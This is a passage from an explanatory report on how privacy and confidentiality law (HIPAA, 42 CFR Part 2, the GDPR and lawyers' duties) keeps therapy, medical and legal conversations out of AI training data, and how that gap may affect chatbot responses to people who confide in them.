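# How confidentiality rules shape what AI models learn about sensitive conversations

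## How missing conversations could change a model's behaviour

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn their behaviour largely from text. Many people now tell them things they might otherwise tell a professional. *Aligning with Lived Experience* (Chandra, Kim and colleagues, 2026) cites OpenAI's count of more than 230 million people a week who bring health and wellness questions to ChatGPT. In a sensitive conversation, somebody discloses health, legal or similarly private matters, usually to a professional bound to secrecy. Law and professional ethics keep most such conversations private, so few enter the text on which developers train or test models. That absence may affect how models respond to people who confide in them, or other parts of their training may make up for it.

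Suppose a client tells a therapist, "I feel worthless." The therapist might answer that this sounds painful and ask what happened this week to bring the feeling on. Counselling researchers call the first half of that reply a reflection, which *Beyond Reflection* (2026) defines as giving the client's feeling back in an empathic way to encourage self-exploration. The second half is an open question. Later the therapist may question the belief itself. In *The Synergistic Process of Improvement in Cognitive Behavioral Therapy for Major Depression*, a patient who had gone through the therapy recalled the therapist asking, "Yes, but is that really true? How can you know for certain?" The therapist deliberately doesn't offer a solution in any of these replies. The tutorial for novice counsellors in *Can LLM-Simulated Practice and Feedback Upskill Human Counselors?* (2025) warns against trying to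 solve the other person's problems for them.

On an online forum, the same sentence would probably get encouragement, advice and a story from someone who has felt the same way. Takizawa, Abedin and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence-Based Alignment of Reddit Peer Advice for Depression and Anxiety*, collected 1,065 posts from a large mental-health forum and the top-ranked reply to each. About a third of the replies that recommended some action told the poster to seek professional help. Others suggested routines, breathing exercises or firmer boundaries with relatives. One reply reassured the poster and added, "try not to guilt trip yourself."

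A textbook would treat a statement of worthlessness as a symptom, since the feeling is common in depression, and a clinician who hears it should ask about suicidal thoughts. For example, one participant in *A qualitative exploration into the experience of mindfulness in moderate-severe persistent depression* described the feeling as very prominent when she was very down, and in a further comment she went straight from worthlessness to the thought of ridding everyone of her presence.

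All three replies are defensible. Takizawa and colleagues found that most of the forum's advice agreed with clinical guidelines. But a forum reply often has to help a stranger in a single message, and a textbook passage isn't written to anyone in particular, whereas the therapist can wait to hear what the client says next. A model trained on a lot of forum and textbook prose, and hardly any therapy, has been shown few examples of therapists waiting like this.

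### Three stages of training

Developers build language models in stages that overlap in practice, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. In pretraining, the model receives text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). The training procedure then adjusts the model's internal weights to make the actual next token more probable, minimising the average of −log p(next token | preceding text). A model scores best on this measure when its probabilities match the frequencies in the corpus. If 45% of the replies to a certain kind of opening give advice, the ideal predictor puts 45% of its probability on advice. Instella-MoE, an openly released model, processed 7.1 trillion tokens in pretraining, according to the *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026).

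Fine-tuning continues a model's training on a chosen set of examples that is smaller than the pretraining corpus, sometimes far smaller. Chandra and colleagues used 3,118 examples. Many fine-tuning examples are demonstrations, which are responses that a person has written or selected for the model to imitate. Some developers add preference tuning, which shows the model a better and a worse response to the same message and trains it to favour the better one.

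In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own responses, receives scores for them, and shifts towards the kinds that score well. The scores may come from people's ratings or from an automatic check, such as whether the answer to a sum is right.

A confidential session could be useful at any of these points, as text to predict, a demonstration to copy, or a standard for the people who do the scoring. Its absence from pretraining alone is therefore not enough to determine how the model will behave.

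### Knowing about therapy and conducting it

Models can learn the facts of psychotherapy from public treatment manuals, diagnostic criteria and exam questions, whatever laws and professional duties govern who may record, keep, share or reuse sensitive conversations. Knowing these facts is different from conducting a conversation, which requires choosing at each turn whether to ask, reflect, wait or advise, given the person involved. For example, a model can define a reflection correctly and still answer "I feel worthless" with five tips.

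Human trainees also acquire knowledge and practical skill in different ways. Trainee therapists spend years studying psychopathology and evidence-based interventions, but *MyMentorLLM* (2026) describes mastery of psychotherapy as fundamentally practical and observes that trainees refine most of their core skills while already treating patients. Similarly, medical students can list the causes of chest pain long before they can take a good history from a frightened patient, and the statute books that law students read don't include interviews in which a client slowly comes to admit what happened.

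For models, the evidence on this point is suggestive. *Psychological Counseling Ability of Large Language Models* (2025) tested models with knowledge, analysis and application questions, and cautions that understanding counselling theory does not necessarily carry over into actual counselling. On a benchmark drawn from a therapists' exam, cited in *Expressing stigma and inappropriate responses* (2025), models were good at intake tasks but weaker on core counselling tasks. Exam questions also differ from a session, where an early mistake can change what the client says afterwards.

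The distinction matters because confidentiality rules withhold the two unequally. They leave the knowledge in print and remove most of the records of conduct.

### The four links

The argument that privacy rules shape model behaviour is a causal chain:

1. **Access.** A rule restricts who can obtain sensitive conversations.
2. **Skew.** The corpus leans towards conversations that were never confidential.
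3. **Imitation.** The model reproduces that lean.
4. **Shortfall.** Its behaviour falls short of a practitioner's.

The link between confidentiality rules and access to data is the easiest to observe. *GDPR compliant collection of Therapist-Patient-Dialogues* (Mayer, Warikoo and colleagues, 2022) describes how sessions in a German psychiatric clinic were recorded and passed to computer scientists at another university. The project went through two ethics committees and a data protection officer. Each patient's consent covered only the stated purpose. European law treats a voice as identifying, so the hospital could not hand over the raw speech. The paper also reports that the scarcity of data has led other researchers to use mock consultations and social media posts. Some of the project's obstacles had little to do with confidentiality, including overlapping voices, uneven recordings, and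 transcription software that copes badly with clinical talk. Many sessions would have gone unrecorded even without privacy rules, so the law accounts for only part of the missing data.

Outsiders can rarely see real counselling sessions, so it is hard for them to check whether a corpus is skewed. *GEMCo* (Steigerwald, Rudolph and colleagues, 2026) uses 124 real German e-mail counselling conversations, donated by clients, to make this comparison. It measures how far the mix of counsellor moves in other conversations differs from the mix in these, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (nothing in common). Two public English corpora scored 0.27 and 0.31, while conversations that counsellors had written or role-played for release scored 0.02. The English corpora also differ in language and format (one consists of online chats, the other of transcribed demonstrations), and these differences account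 for an unknown part of the distance.

An experiment by Chandra and colleagues gives evidence of imitation. They took support threads from Reddit, used a model to condense the comments on each post into one reply, and fine-tuned three small models on the results. The two general-purpose models had mostly suggested self-soothing and reframing, but after fine-tuning they gave more problem-focused recommendations. The average share of their recommendations that matched the community's rose from 30% to 47% in one model and from 32% to 50% in the other. The third model, already specialised in medicine, started at 46% and hardly changed. So models do imitate the conversations they are trained on, but incompletely, at least at this size. The shifts also varied with the community, and on posts about trauma, emotional coping remained the most frequent suggestion in all three models. The experiment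 did not include models fine-tuned on confidential sessions, so it doesn't show how much more like a therapist such sessions would have made them.

Other claims about imitation are still conjecture. Qi and Inaba (2026), in *CounselTraj*, found that 67.4% of counsellor turns in a Chinese corpus of machine-written counselling end in a question mark. They infer that models trained on such dialogues "may learn" rigid habits. That is plausible, but the figure describes only the corpus.

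Showing that a model falls short requires a standard as well as a measurement, because a model can differ from practitioners without doing worse, and practitioners differ among themselves. A shortfall also doesn't prove that confidentiality rules caused it. If tests find that models give too much advice, the cause may be the training corpus, but it may also be reinforcement learning, if the people who rate responses prefer answers that look immediately useful.

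### An invented example

Some made-up numbers show how strong the imitation link would be if nothing interfered with it. Let advice fill 10% of the professional's turns in confidential sessions and 45% of the helper's turns in public conversations. Let 1% of the training conversations be confidential, and let all conversations be equally long. A model that reproduces the overall mixture will then give advice in

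0.01 × 10% + 0.99 × 45% = 44.65%

of its turns, or about 44.7%. The confidential sessions have moved it by about a third of a percentage point. Ten times as many of them, a tenth of the whole, would still leave advice at 41.5%. To get halfway from the public rate to the confidential one, half of the training conversations would have to be confidential.

These figures are invented, and the 45% is high compared with at least one real corpus. *An Offline Mobile Conversational Agent for Mental Health Support* (2025) reports that suggestions make up 14.69% of the supporters' moves in ESConv, a public collection of emotional-support chats between trained crowd workers and help-seekers.

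The calculation also leaves out models' ability to respond to signs of the setting, which they do well because they predict the next words from the words before. If a conversation opens in a way that is 99 times as common in confidential sessions as in public ones, that cue exactly offsets the 99-to-1 imbalance in the corpus. The ideal predictor then gives each setting equal weight, and its advice rate drops to 27.5%. A stronger cue would bring the rate closer to 10%. A small share of confidential text can therefore have a large effect on the model's behaviour, provided that there is enough to learn from and the model can tell when it applies. If there is no confidential text, no cue can produce a pattern that the corpus lacks, and whatever the model has of that pattern must come from somewhere else.

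### Why the chain can break

One such source is writing about practice. *coTherapist* (2026) assembled therapy manuals, clinical textbooks and 552 transcripts of lecture videos for a small model meant to assist mental-health professionals, partly to capture how clinicians teach other clinicians. A manual that walks through a line of questioning shows some of what clinicians do as well as what they know, but it tends to leave out the client who shrugs, changes the subject or answers in one word.

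Instructions also affect a model's behaviour. Without retraining a model, a developer can tell it to ask about the person's situation before suggesting anything, and the model may comply even though most of its training text does the opposite. It may not keep following a one-sentence instruction over a forty-turn conversation.

The most powerful of these is probably feedback. In the invented example, scores that cut the odds of advice about sevenfold would lower the rate of advice from 44.7% to roughly 10% without any additional transcripts. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes a similar use of feedback. More than 170 clinicians supported work on the model, some by writing ideal responses and others by rating the model's own. The company estimated that responses falling short of its written guides to the desired behaviour became 65 to 80%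 less common across several mental-health domains. The guides deal mainly with emergencies and emotional dependence on the chatbot, so the estimate is little evidence of how the model would handle an ordinary hour of therapy. The clinicians agreed with one another about individual responses only 71 to 77% of the time, which limits how precisely their feedback can define the desired behaviour.

Experiments outside counselling confirm that a model's final behaviour need not follow its training mixture. In *Echo Chamber*, Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025) trained small models from scratch on known blends of mathematical text and then rewarded them for correct answers. One model began by writing 62% of its solutions in the style of one dataset and 28% in the style of another. Within one pass through the practice problems, it was writing almost entirely in the second style. When the researchers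 doubled the amount of the first dataset in pretraining, a model with a similar starting split shifted to the first style instead and ended up less accurate. In both cases one style became dominant during reinforcement learning, which an average like 44.7% would not have predicted.

Researchers disagree about how far feedback can take a model beyond what it learned in pretraining. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) summarises one prominent view, that reinforcement learning mostly makes a model do reliably what it could already do occasionally. If that is right, feedback has nothing to amplify when a way of talking is wholly absent from the corpus. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026) offers a counterexample from a controlled reasoning task, in which models built new strategies out of simple steps. They did so reliably only when they had seen those steps in short chains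 during pretraining. A control model that had seen the steps about as often, but not chained together, did not develop in the same way. A reasoning task alone can't show whether this applies to counselling. If it does, losing the order of moves in a session may matter more than seeing any one move less often. Reflections and open questions are common in the public record, but a whole hour of them, with a client answering, is much harder to find.

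### Evidence for each link

Legal texts establish what a clinic or law firm may share, but not what developers would have collected if they had been free to. Dataset inventories and text comparisons can only partly test for skew, because many developers disclose little about their training data. Only training experiments can isolate imitation, since they change the training data and keep the rest of the procedure the same. Behaviour tests measure how far models fall short of practitioners, while case histories and clinical trials show whether the shortfall makes any difference to the person seeking help. To assess remedies, researchers use mathematical proofs and simulated attacks to estimate how much a model trained on real sessions could reveal about the people in them, and therefore how far access to those sessions can be widened without breaking the promise of secrecy that led clients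 to speak.

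## What the law allows to be used for training

How a conversation can legally enter a training corpus depends on who holds it, because confidentiality rules apply to particular people and institutions. When a woman in Chicago tells a psychologist that she feels worthless, federal health-privacy law normally covers the psychologist's record of the conversation. If she types the same sentence into ChatGPT, that law doesn't apply to the company that receives it. In Berlin, European law would cover both copies.

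An American clinic can usually release patient records without asking anyone once it has removed identifying details. A European clinic usually needs the patient's explicit consent or a research exemption, and an American lawyer can do very little without the client's agreement. Clinics might still choose not to share records when the law allows it, and companies might use data without waiting for permission.

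### Whom HIPAA binds

The main American rule is the Privacy Rule, which federal regulators wrote under the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996 (HIPAA). It binds "covered entities", which according to HHS, the US health department, are health plans, the clearinghouses that process claims, and health care providers who carry out certain administrative and financial transactions electronically. It also binds business associates, which are outside firms that handle patient information for a covered entity, such as a company whose software transcribes sessions. A therapist who takes only private payment and never bills electronically may fall outside HIPAA, though state law and professional ethics still apply.

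HIPAA protects information that relates to a person's health, care or payment for care and that could reasonably identify them, whether it is on paper, in a computer or spoken. This includes recorded sessions. *Uses and disclosures for which an authorization is required* (2020), a section of the Code of Federal Regulations, requires a covered entity to get the patient's authorization to use this information unless HIPAA permits the use without it.

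Some permitted uses leave room for training. A hospital may use records for its own "health care operations", which include quality improvement, so it could plausibly train an internal model on identifiable consultations without asking the patients. An ethics or privacy board can waive the requirement for patient authorization if a study poses minimal risk to privacy and would be impracticable without the waiver. Researchers who sign an agreement can receive a "limited data set", which keeps dates and towns but drops names and other direct identifiers. None of these routes would let a hospital publish the conversations or give a chatbot company identifiable records for the company's own products.

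Software vendors face a similar limit. Under the federal regulations in the eCFR, a vendor's contract may not authorise uses of patient information that would be unlawful for the clinic, except for the vendor's own management and administration and for combining data on behalf of the clinics it serves. The management exception doesn't mention product development, though a vendor might argue that improving its product is part of managing its business. A vendor can avoid this dispute by removing the identities first.

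### Two ways to de-identify a record

De-identification means removing or altering details so that a record no longer identifies a person. HIPAA does not require the patient's consent for this. A covered entity, such as a clinic, may de-identify records itself or send them to a business associate to de-identify, even if the clinic has no use for the result. The business associate may de-identify records only as far as its contract allows.

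Safe Harbor, the simpler of HIPAA's two methods, is a checklist. The holder removes 18 kinds of identifier, including names, contact details, account numbers, full-face photographs and voice prints. The holder keeps only the year from dates and records ages over 89 as "90 or older". Places smaller than a state are also removed, but the holder can keep the first three digits of a postal code if the area sharing those digits has more than 20,000 people. The checklist also covers identifiers of the patient's relatives, employers and household members. It does not require the holder to remove the therapist's name.

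Suppose a client says, "Since my brother Daniel's crash on 3 March I can't drive past the Millbrook fire station, and I'm the only woman on the crew." After the holder removes the listed identifiers, the sentence reads, "Since my brother's crash I can't drive past the fire station, and I'm the only woman on the crew." Her colleagues would still recognise her at once, even though strangers couldn't identify her.

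Two further conditions might require the holder to remove the last clause. The final item on the checklist covers any other unique identifying characteristic, and the holder must not have "actual knowledge" that the remaining text could identify someone. HHS gives the example of a patient whose record lists the occupation "former president of the State University", which the holder would have to delete. It is less clear whether the holder would have to delete a description of someone as the only woman on her fire crew, because there are thousands of crews and the text doesn't name hers.

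HHS interprets "actual knowledge" narrowly, as clear and direct awareness that the text at hand could identify a person. A clinic does not have actual knowledge merely because it has read studies of re-identification (working out whom a de-identified record is about), and it need not assume that every recipient has the researchers' skills. HHS wanted Safe Harbor to be simple to apply, which would be difficult if the test changed with the latest research.

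The checklist of identifiers works better for databases than for conversations. A billing table has a column labelled "name", but in free text the holder has to recognise an identifier before removing it, which HHS accepts is sometimes impossible. For example, if an intake note contains only the words "Newark, NJ", they might be the patient's address or the site of a car accident, so the holder may leave them in. Therapy sessions consist mostly of narratives about a patient's history or way of life, which HHS warns can readily reveal who the patient is.

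The alternative to Safe Harbor is expert determination. Someone with suitable statistical training must find and document that the risk of the anticipated recipient identifying a patient is "very small", even with other information the recipient could reasonably get. HIPAA sets no numerical threshold. Because the test refers to a particular recipient, an expert might approve transcripts for a locked research server but not for publication. The expert may also keep some details that Safe Harbor would delete, such as the order and spacing of sessions, if the overall risk stays very small.

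Text that passes either test is no longer protected health information, so HIPAA no longer restricts it. The holder may publish it, sell it or train a model on it without a contract forbidding re-identification. HHS acknowledges that some risk of re-identification remains even when the holder has de-identified the text correctly. If a clinic re-identifies such a record, HIPAA protects the record again. But the rule binds only covered entities and their business associates, so a model developer outside the health system who worked out a client's name would not violate HIPAA.

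The news site ClearHealthCosts (2026) reported that SimplePractice, a practice-management company with 250,000 therapists among its users, had begun keeping de-identified transcripts from its AI note-taking tool. Therapists who first enable the tool on or after June 16, 2026 are opted in by default and can opt out for a single session, a client or their whole caseload. When asked whether this complied with HIPAA's rule against using more patient information than necessary, the company said it applied Safe Harbor first and so did not use protected health information for this purpose. It also said that no AI system learns directly from the sessions, and that it uses the transcripts to evaluate and improve the instructions for drafting notes. HIPAA would allow much more than that, so clients depend on the company to keep its current policy.

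Therapists raised objections that the checklist does not address. The Psychotherapy Action Network, an advocacy group, questioned whether clients had given informed consent and what the company might do with the transcripts later. The American Psychological Association's ethics code requires psychologists to get permission before recording a client. The code's rule on publishing material from therapy is closer to HIPAA, because it accepts reasonable steps to disguise the client as an alternative to written consent.

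### Whether a transcript is a psychotherapy note

HIPAA mostly treats all health information alike, but gives special protection to psychotherapy notes. HHS defines these as notes that a mental health professional takes to document or analyse what was said in a counselling session, and keeps separate from the rest of the medical record. They exclude session times, medication, test results, and summaries of diagnosis or progress. With few exceptions, a covered entity needs the patient's authorization to disclose them, even to another clinician treating the same patient.

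It is unclear whether a full transcript counts as psychotherapy notes. The definition, reproduced in Bricker Graydon's *HIPAA Privacy Regulations*, covers notes recorded "in any medium", and a transcript documents a conversation more fully than ordinary notes do. HHS also gives these notes special treatment partly because their contents are sensitive, and a transcript is at least as sensitive. However, the definition requires a professional to have recorded the notes, and HHS describes them as the therapist's personal notes, so a transcript made by software may not qualify. The strongest objection is that the notes must be kept separate, so a transcript stored in the client's ordinary electronic record fails the definition whatever it contains.

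Whether a transcript counts as psychotherapy notes affects whether a clinic can de-identify it without the client's authorization. The authorization requirement for psychotherapy notes applies "notwithstanding" the rest of the Privacy Rule, and it covers uses as well as disclosures. Read literally, it requires a clinic to get the client's authorization even to make a de-identified copy. The clinic needs no authorization to de-identify a transcript that is ordinary health information. A therapist who stores transcripts apart from the main record may therefore give clients more control over them than one who files them in it.

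Under one exception, a covered entity may use psychotherapy notes without authorization in its own training programmes, where students, trainees or practitioners learn counselling under supervision. Regulators wrote this exception for human learners, so a company would have trouble using it to justify fine-tuning a model on the notes.

General medicine doesn't have the special category, but it is also unclear there what a transcript counts as. *Impact of Ambient Scribes on Primary Care Communication Pathways* points out that AI scribes, which listen to a consultation and draft the doctor's note, often produce full transcripts or recordings too. These capture asides that a doctor would once have left out of the note, and remarks about relatives who never agreed to a recording. It is unsettled how these transcripts and recordings relate to the formal health record. According to research by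 Gerke and Simon, cited in *Using ambient AI in clinical consultations*, vendors also vary in how they retain audio, transcripts and notes.

### Substance-use records and state laws

Federal law is stricter about records of addiction treatment. The regulation, 42 CFR Part 2, applies to federally assisted treatment programmes and to many of those who lawfully receive their records. Most addiction treatment programmes are federally assisted. The rule's main purpose is to prevent fear of prosecution from deterring people from treatment. Without the patient's consent or a court order, nobody may use the records against the patient in legal proceedings.

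A 2024 revision brought Part 2 closer to HIPAA. Patients can now consent once to all future uses for treatment, payment and health care operations, and session notes that counsellors keep separately have their own protected category. Part 2 restricts records that would identify someone as having, or having had, a substance use disorder. A properly de-identified conversation falls outside that restriction, so it can be used for training in much the same way as under HIPAA, although a mistake in de-identification could do the patient more harm.

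States may set stricter rules than HIPAA's, and several have recently passed laws about AI in mental health. Most of these regulate what a chatbot may do or claim. Illinois's HB 1806, passed in 2025, prohibits companies from offering AI therapy without a licensed professional and limits what professionals may delegate to AI. According to Supanote, a vendor of note-taking software, the law also requires separate consent before a therapist records a session for AI transcription. This requirement lets clients prevent a transcript from being made, but it doesn't directly determine what may happen to a de-identified transcript afterwards.

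With some exceptions, Utah's 2025 law on mental health chatbots forbids suppliers to sell or share what users type, or identifiable health information about them. The ban concerns transfers to third parties, so a supplier that trains its own model on the conversations isn't obviously breaking it. California treats businesses that market digital mental health services as health care providers under its medical confidentiality law. Washington's My Health My Data Act applies to many companies that HIPAA doesn't cover, and requires consent to collect health data beyond what a requested service needs. Some of these definitions fit a general-purpose chatbot used for support better than others.

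### European law

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to almost any organisation that processes personal data, which means any information relating to an identifiable living person. This includes hospitals, solo therapists, chatbot developers and foreign companies that offer services to people in the EU.

Training on a sensitive conversation has to satisfy two articles of the GDPR. Article 6 requires a lawful basis for any processing of personal data, such as consent or a "legitimate interest" that the person's rights don't outweigh. Article 9 also prohibits processing special categories of data, including health data, unless an exception applies. A developer with a legitimate interest under Article 6 therefore still needs an Article 9 exception to use a therapy transcript.

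Explicit consent is the simplest exception. It has to be specific, so a client who agrees to a recording for supervision has not agreed to its use in training a commercial model. Mayer and colleagues described a German clinic whose consent forms were limited in this way. A client may also withdraw consent at any time. The clinic can then delete the recording, but it is hard to remove one client's influence from a trained model.

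Research is another exception. It must be based on EU or national law that provides safeguards, so the conditions vary by country. Germany, for example, permits research on health data without consent if the researcher's interests substantially outweigh the patient's. The GDPR's preamble gives research a broad meaning that includes privately funded technological development, so companies can argue that training a model qualifies. But training a commercial product is not research just because engineers learn something from it.

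Professional secrecy rules also apply. In Germany, a doctor, psychologist or lawyer who reveals a client's secret without authority can go to prison for up to a year. A clinic with a legal basis under the GDPR for sharing transcripts must still make sure that its staff are allowed to disclose them.

### Pseudonymous data, anonymous data and the model itself

European law has no equivalent of the Safe Harbor checklist. The GDPR does not cover anonymous information, which is information that no one could use to identify a person by means they are reasonably likely to use, given the cost, the time and the available technology. Data is pseudonymous if someone has replaced the names with codes but separately kept the information that links the codes to people. As long as a clinic holds that information, or the original recordings, the coded transcripts remain personal data for the clinic.

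It was long disputed whether pseudonymised data is personal data for someone who receives it. The EU's Court of Justice addressed this in September 2025, in a case about an EU agency that had collected comments from the shareholders and creditors of a failed Spanish bank. The agency replaced their names with codes and passed some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte. The court held that pseudonymised data is not always personal data for everyone. If a recipient has no realistic means of identifying the people, the data may not be personal for that recipient. The agency, which could identify the commenters, still had to tell them, when it collected their comments, who might receive them.

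In counselling, the ruling could help a developer that receives coded transcripts and has neither the key nor any realistic way of recognising the speakers. The clinic would gain less because it would still be disclosing personal data from its own point of view, so it would still need an Article 9 exception and have to inform its clients. An hour of talk about a marriage also reveals much more about the speaker than a comment on a bank's collapse reveals about its author, so a developer might be able to identify a client from what the client said, even without the key.

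A trained model raises the same problem, because it can sometimes reproduce parts of its training data. In a December 2024 opinion, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, rejected the view that a model trained on personal data is always anonymous. A model counts as anonymous only if it is very unlikely that anyone could extract personal data about the people in the training set, or obtain such data through ordinary queries, and regulators should check this case by case. If the model fails this test, the GDPR covers it as well as the transcripts. The Board also accepted that a legitimate interest can sometimes justify training, but it did not analyse the Article 9 exceptions, which matter most for therapy.

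The European Health Data Space, an EU regulation that entered into force in 2025, will open another route to training on health data. From March 2029, when most of its rules on reusing health data take effect, researchers and companies will be able to request access to health records from a public body. The regulation lists training and testing algorithms among the permitted purposes. Patients may opt out. Those granted access will work in a secure computing environment and may take out only results that contain no personal data, so a model that had memorised patients' words would presumably have to stay in that environment.

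The Health Data Space suits hospital records better than psychotherapy. Unless a member state decides otherwise, the duty to supply data doesn't apply to individuals or very small firms, and many therapists practise alone. The scheme also may not cover a recording that never enters a health record. But if a large clinic keeps transcripts in its records, the scheme could give developers access without asking each patient, as the GDPR's consent route requires them to do.

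### The proposed changes to the GDPR

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending the GDPR as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. One amendment would have written the idea behind the court's ruling into the definition of personal data. According to the Italian newspaper Il Sole 24 Ore, the GDPR would have applied only to those actually able to re-identify the person. In February 2026 the EU's data protection authorities opposed this change in a joint opinion, which the legal news site Lexgo summarised under the heading "a red line".

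Two other amendments concern AI. Article 88c would confirm that developers can rely on legitimate interest to build and run AI systems. ztfr.eu's *The Digital Omnibus and AI* explains that a new exception in Article 9 would cover sensitive data that "ends up" in training sets. The Commission designed the exception for data collected incidentally, and developers would have to try to avoid collecting sensitive data and remove any they found, or protect it if removal took disproportionate effort. A company that found some posts about depression among billions of web pages might benefit, but one that set out to acquire therapy sessions would find it hard to qualify because it collected the sensitive data deliberately.

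None of this was law by late October 2026. *Digital rulebook* (2026), from the Council of the EU, announced that the member states had settled their negotiating position on October 21. White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that they kept the existing definition of personal data and added standards for pseudonymisation. They also supported the use of sensitive data in AI training, with new safeguards. Negotiations on a final text can begin only once the European Parliament has its own position. Two weeks earlier, its camps were still far from agreement, Ströbele Romero (2026) reports in *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co*.

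The privacy campaigners at noyb, in *AI* (2026), call the member states' text a "digital expropriation". They argue that it would presume a legitimate interest in almost any use of personal data for AI, including decades-old chats. They also argue that the safeguards it mentions only repeat existing duties. If they are right, old private messages would become much easier to use under Article 6. Developers would still need an Article 9 exception to use health details in those messages, and therapists would still be bound by professional secrecy. The amendments would therefore help developers who already hold many informal conversations more than those who want data from clinics.

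### Lawyers and their clients

In the United States, two rules that people often confuse protect what clients tell their lawyers. The duty of confidentiality is a professional rule about what a lawyer may reveal. Privilege is a rule of evidence that lets a client keep communications with a lawyer out of legal proceedings. The Supreme Court established a similar privilege for psychotherapy in federal courts in *Jaffee v. Redmond* (1996).

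The duty of confidentiality is the direct obstacle to training. Under the American Bar Association's Model Rule 1.6, which most states have adopted in some form, a lawyer may not reveal any information relating to a client's case without the client's informed consent. The rule allows disclosures needed to do the work and a few others, such as those made to prevent serious injury. The duty continues after the case ends.

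Lawyers have no checklist that releases them from their duty of confidentiality. The closest equivalent is an official comment on the rule, which lets them discuss a case as a hypothetical if there is no reasonable likelihood that listeners could work out the client or the situation. Lawyers are also not supposed to reveal harmless-looking details that could reasonably lead someone to the protected information. A firm could argue that thoroughly altered client interviews meet this standard. But the facts of a dispute are often in public court filings, and anyone could match them to the interview, so few firms would want to rely on this argument to use a whole archive for training.

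The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512, from July 2024, applies lawyers' duty of confidentiality to generative AI. A lawyer must get a client's informed consent before entering the client's information into a tool that learns from what users type. A standard paragraph in the engagement letter isn't enough, because the client has to understand the particular risk. The opinion is advisory, but state bars and courts often follow the Association's reasoning. Consent is therefore the only dependable basis for putting client information into such a tool, and a client in the middle of a lawsuit has little reason to give it.

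Privilege affects training less directly, since it governs what a court can compel people to disclose. A federal ruling from February 2026 shows how the two can be connected. Bradley Heppner, an executive charged with defrauding investors of more than $150 million, had used Anthropic's chatbot Claude to prepare reports on possible defence strategies after learning that he was the target of an investigation. The FBI seized about 31 documents recording these exchanges. Heppner's lawyers argued that the documents were privileged because he had used information from counsel and had meant to discuss the results with them, which he later did.

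Rakoff (2026), in *United States of America v. Bradley Heppner*, rejected the claim of privilege. Privilege protects communications between client and lawyer that are made for the purpose of legal advice and that both intend to keep, and do keep, confidential. Claude is not a lawyer, and the judge considered that enough by itself to reject the claim. The exchanges were also not confidential, because Anthropic had told users in its privacy policy that it collected their conversations, used them for training and might disclose them to third parties, including government authorities. Any privileged information from Heppner's lawyers lost its protection when he typed it into Claude. Whether he used Claude for the purpose of legal advice was a closer question, but no lawyer had told him to use it. The judge suggested that if one had, Claude might arguably have counted as the lawyer's agent.

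Heppner also lost on the work-product doctrine, which protects material prepared for litigation, because counsel had not directed him to make the documents and they did not record counsel's strategy. The law on this doctrine is less settled. Rakoff disagreed with an earlier decision from the same district, and AI Law Wiki's *United States v Heppner* pairs the case with *Warner v. Gilbarco*, in which a court protected work product that someone had prepared with AI.

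Venable's *AI, Privilege, and the Heppner Ruling* (2026) stresses that the judge applied ordinary principles, and it rejects some commentators' conclusion that any use of AI destroys privilege. A firm that used a business product with strict confidentiality terms would have a better case than Heppner did. Still, the ruling gives law firms another reason to keep client conversations out of training data, because the judge treated a company's right to train on a conversation as evidence that the conversation was not confidential. A firm that grants that right could weaken its client's privilege as well as breach its own duty.

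### Why chatbot conversations fall outside

Most of these protections depend on a professional or an institution that a consumer chatbot lacks. A company that offers a chatbot directly to the public is usually neither a covered entity nor a business associate, so HIPAA doesn't apply. If the company supplies the same model to a hospital under a business associate contract, HIPAA does apply to the patient information it handles there. The chatbot also has no professional licence to revoke. Rakoff wrote that no relationship of the kind privilege requires "exists, or could exist" between a user and a platform such as Claude.

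The remaining limits in the United States come mostly from the company's own privacy policy and general consumer law. The Federal Trade Commission can act against a company that breaks its privacy promises, but this does little for users when the policy openly permits training. State laws such as Washington's add some protection. Companies' policies on training differ and often let users opt out.

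People can also give up some legal protections for a copy of a conversation by sharing it themselves. A patient has a right to copies of most of their medical record and may paste one into a chatbot to ask what it means. HIPAA still covers the hospital's copy, but the pasted copy falls under the chatbot company's terms. In Europe, the GDPR covers both copies, and a user's remark about their depression counts as health data no matter who receives it. But a chatbot company can ask its users for consent on a screen they already see, while a clinic has to recruit patients one by one.

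The table sets out the main legal routes for each type of conversation.

| Conversation | Main rules | Routes into training data |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy session or medical consultation, US | HIPAA; state law; professional ethics | De-identification by checklist or expert; patient's authorization; research under a board's waiver; a provider's internal quality work |
| Therapist's separate psychotherapy notes, US | HIPAA's special category | Client's authorization, with few exceptions |
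| Addiction treatment, US | 42 CFR Part 2, usually with HIPAA | Patient's consent; research under set conditions; de-identification |
| Therapy session or medical consultation, EU | GDPR Articles 6 and 9; professional secrecy | Explicit consent; national research law; full anonymisation; from 2029, a permit under the Health Data Space for data within its scope |
| Lawyer's interview with a client, US | Duty of confidentiality; privilege | Client's informed consent; heavy disguise is possible in theory but risky |
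| Consumer chatbot conversation, US | Company's terms; consumer law; some state health-data laws | Use under the company's terms, with consent where state law requires it |
| Consumer chatbot conversation, EU | GDPR Articles 6 and 9 | A lawful basis, plus explicit consent for health details in most cases |
| Public forum post about one's health | Platform's terms; in the EU, the GDPR | Few privacy limits in the US; in the EU, a lawful basis and proof that the author clearly meant to make the details public |
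| Role-play with no real client | Agreement with the participants | The participants' permission |

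## Which conversations are in the datasets and which are missing

Most conversations in the open counselling datasets are ones that nobody had a duty to keep secret. Crowd workers chatted for pay, professionals acted out sessions for training videos, and publishers released demonstration sessions for students. Researchers have also obtained thousands of real sessions, but usually they either can't share them or share only versions that a language model has rewritten. Medicine is similar, although hospitals hold far more written notes than recorded talk. In law, the public record is enormous but includes very little of what clients tell their lawyers in private.

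### Therapy and emotional support

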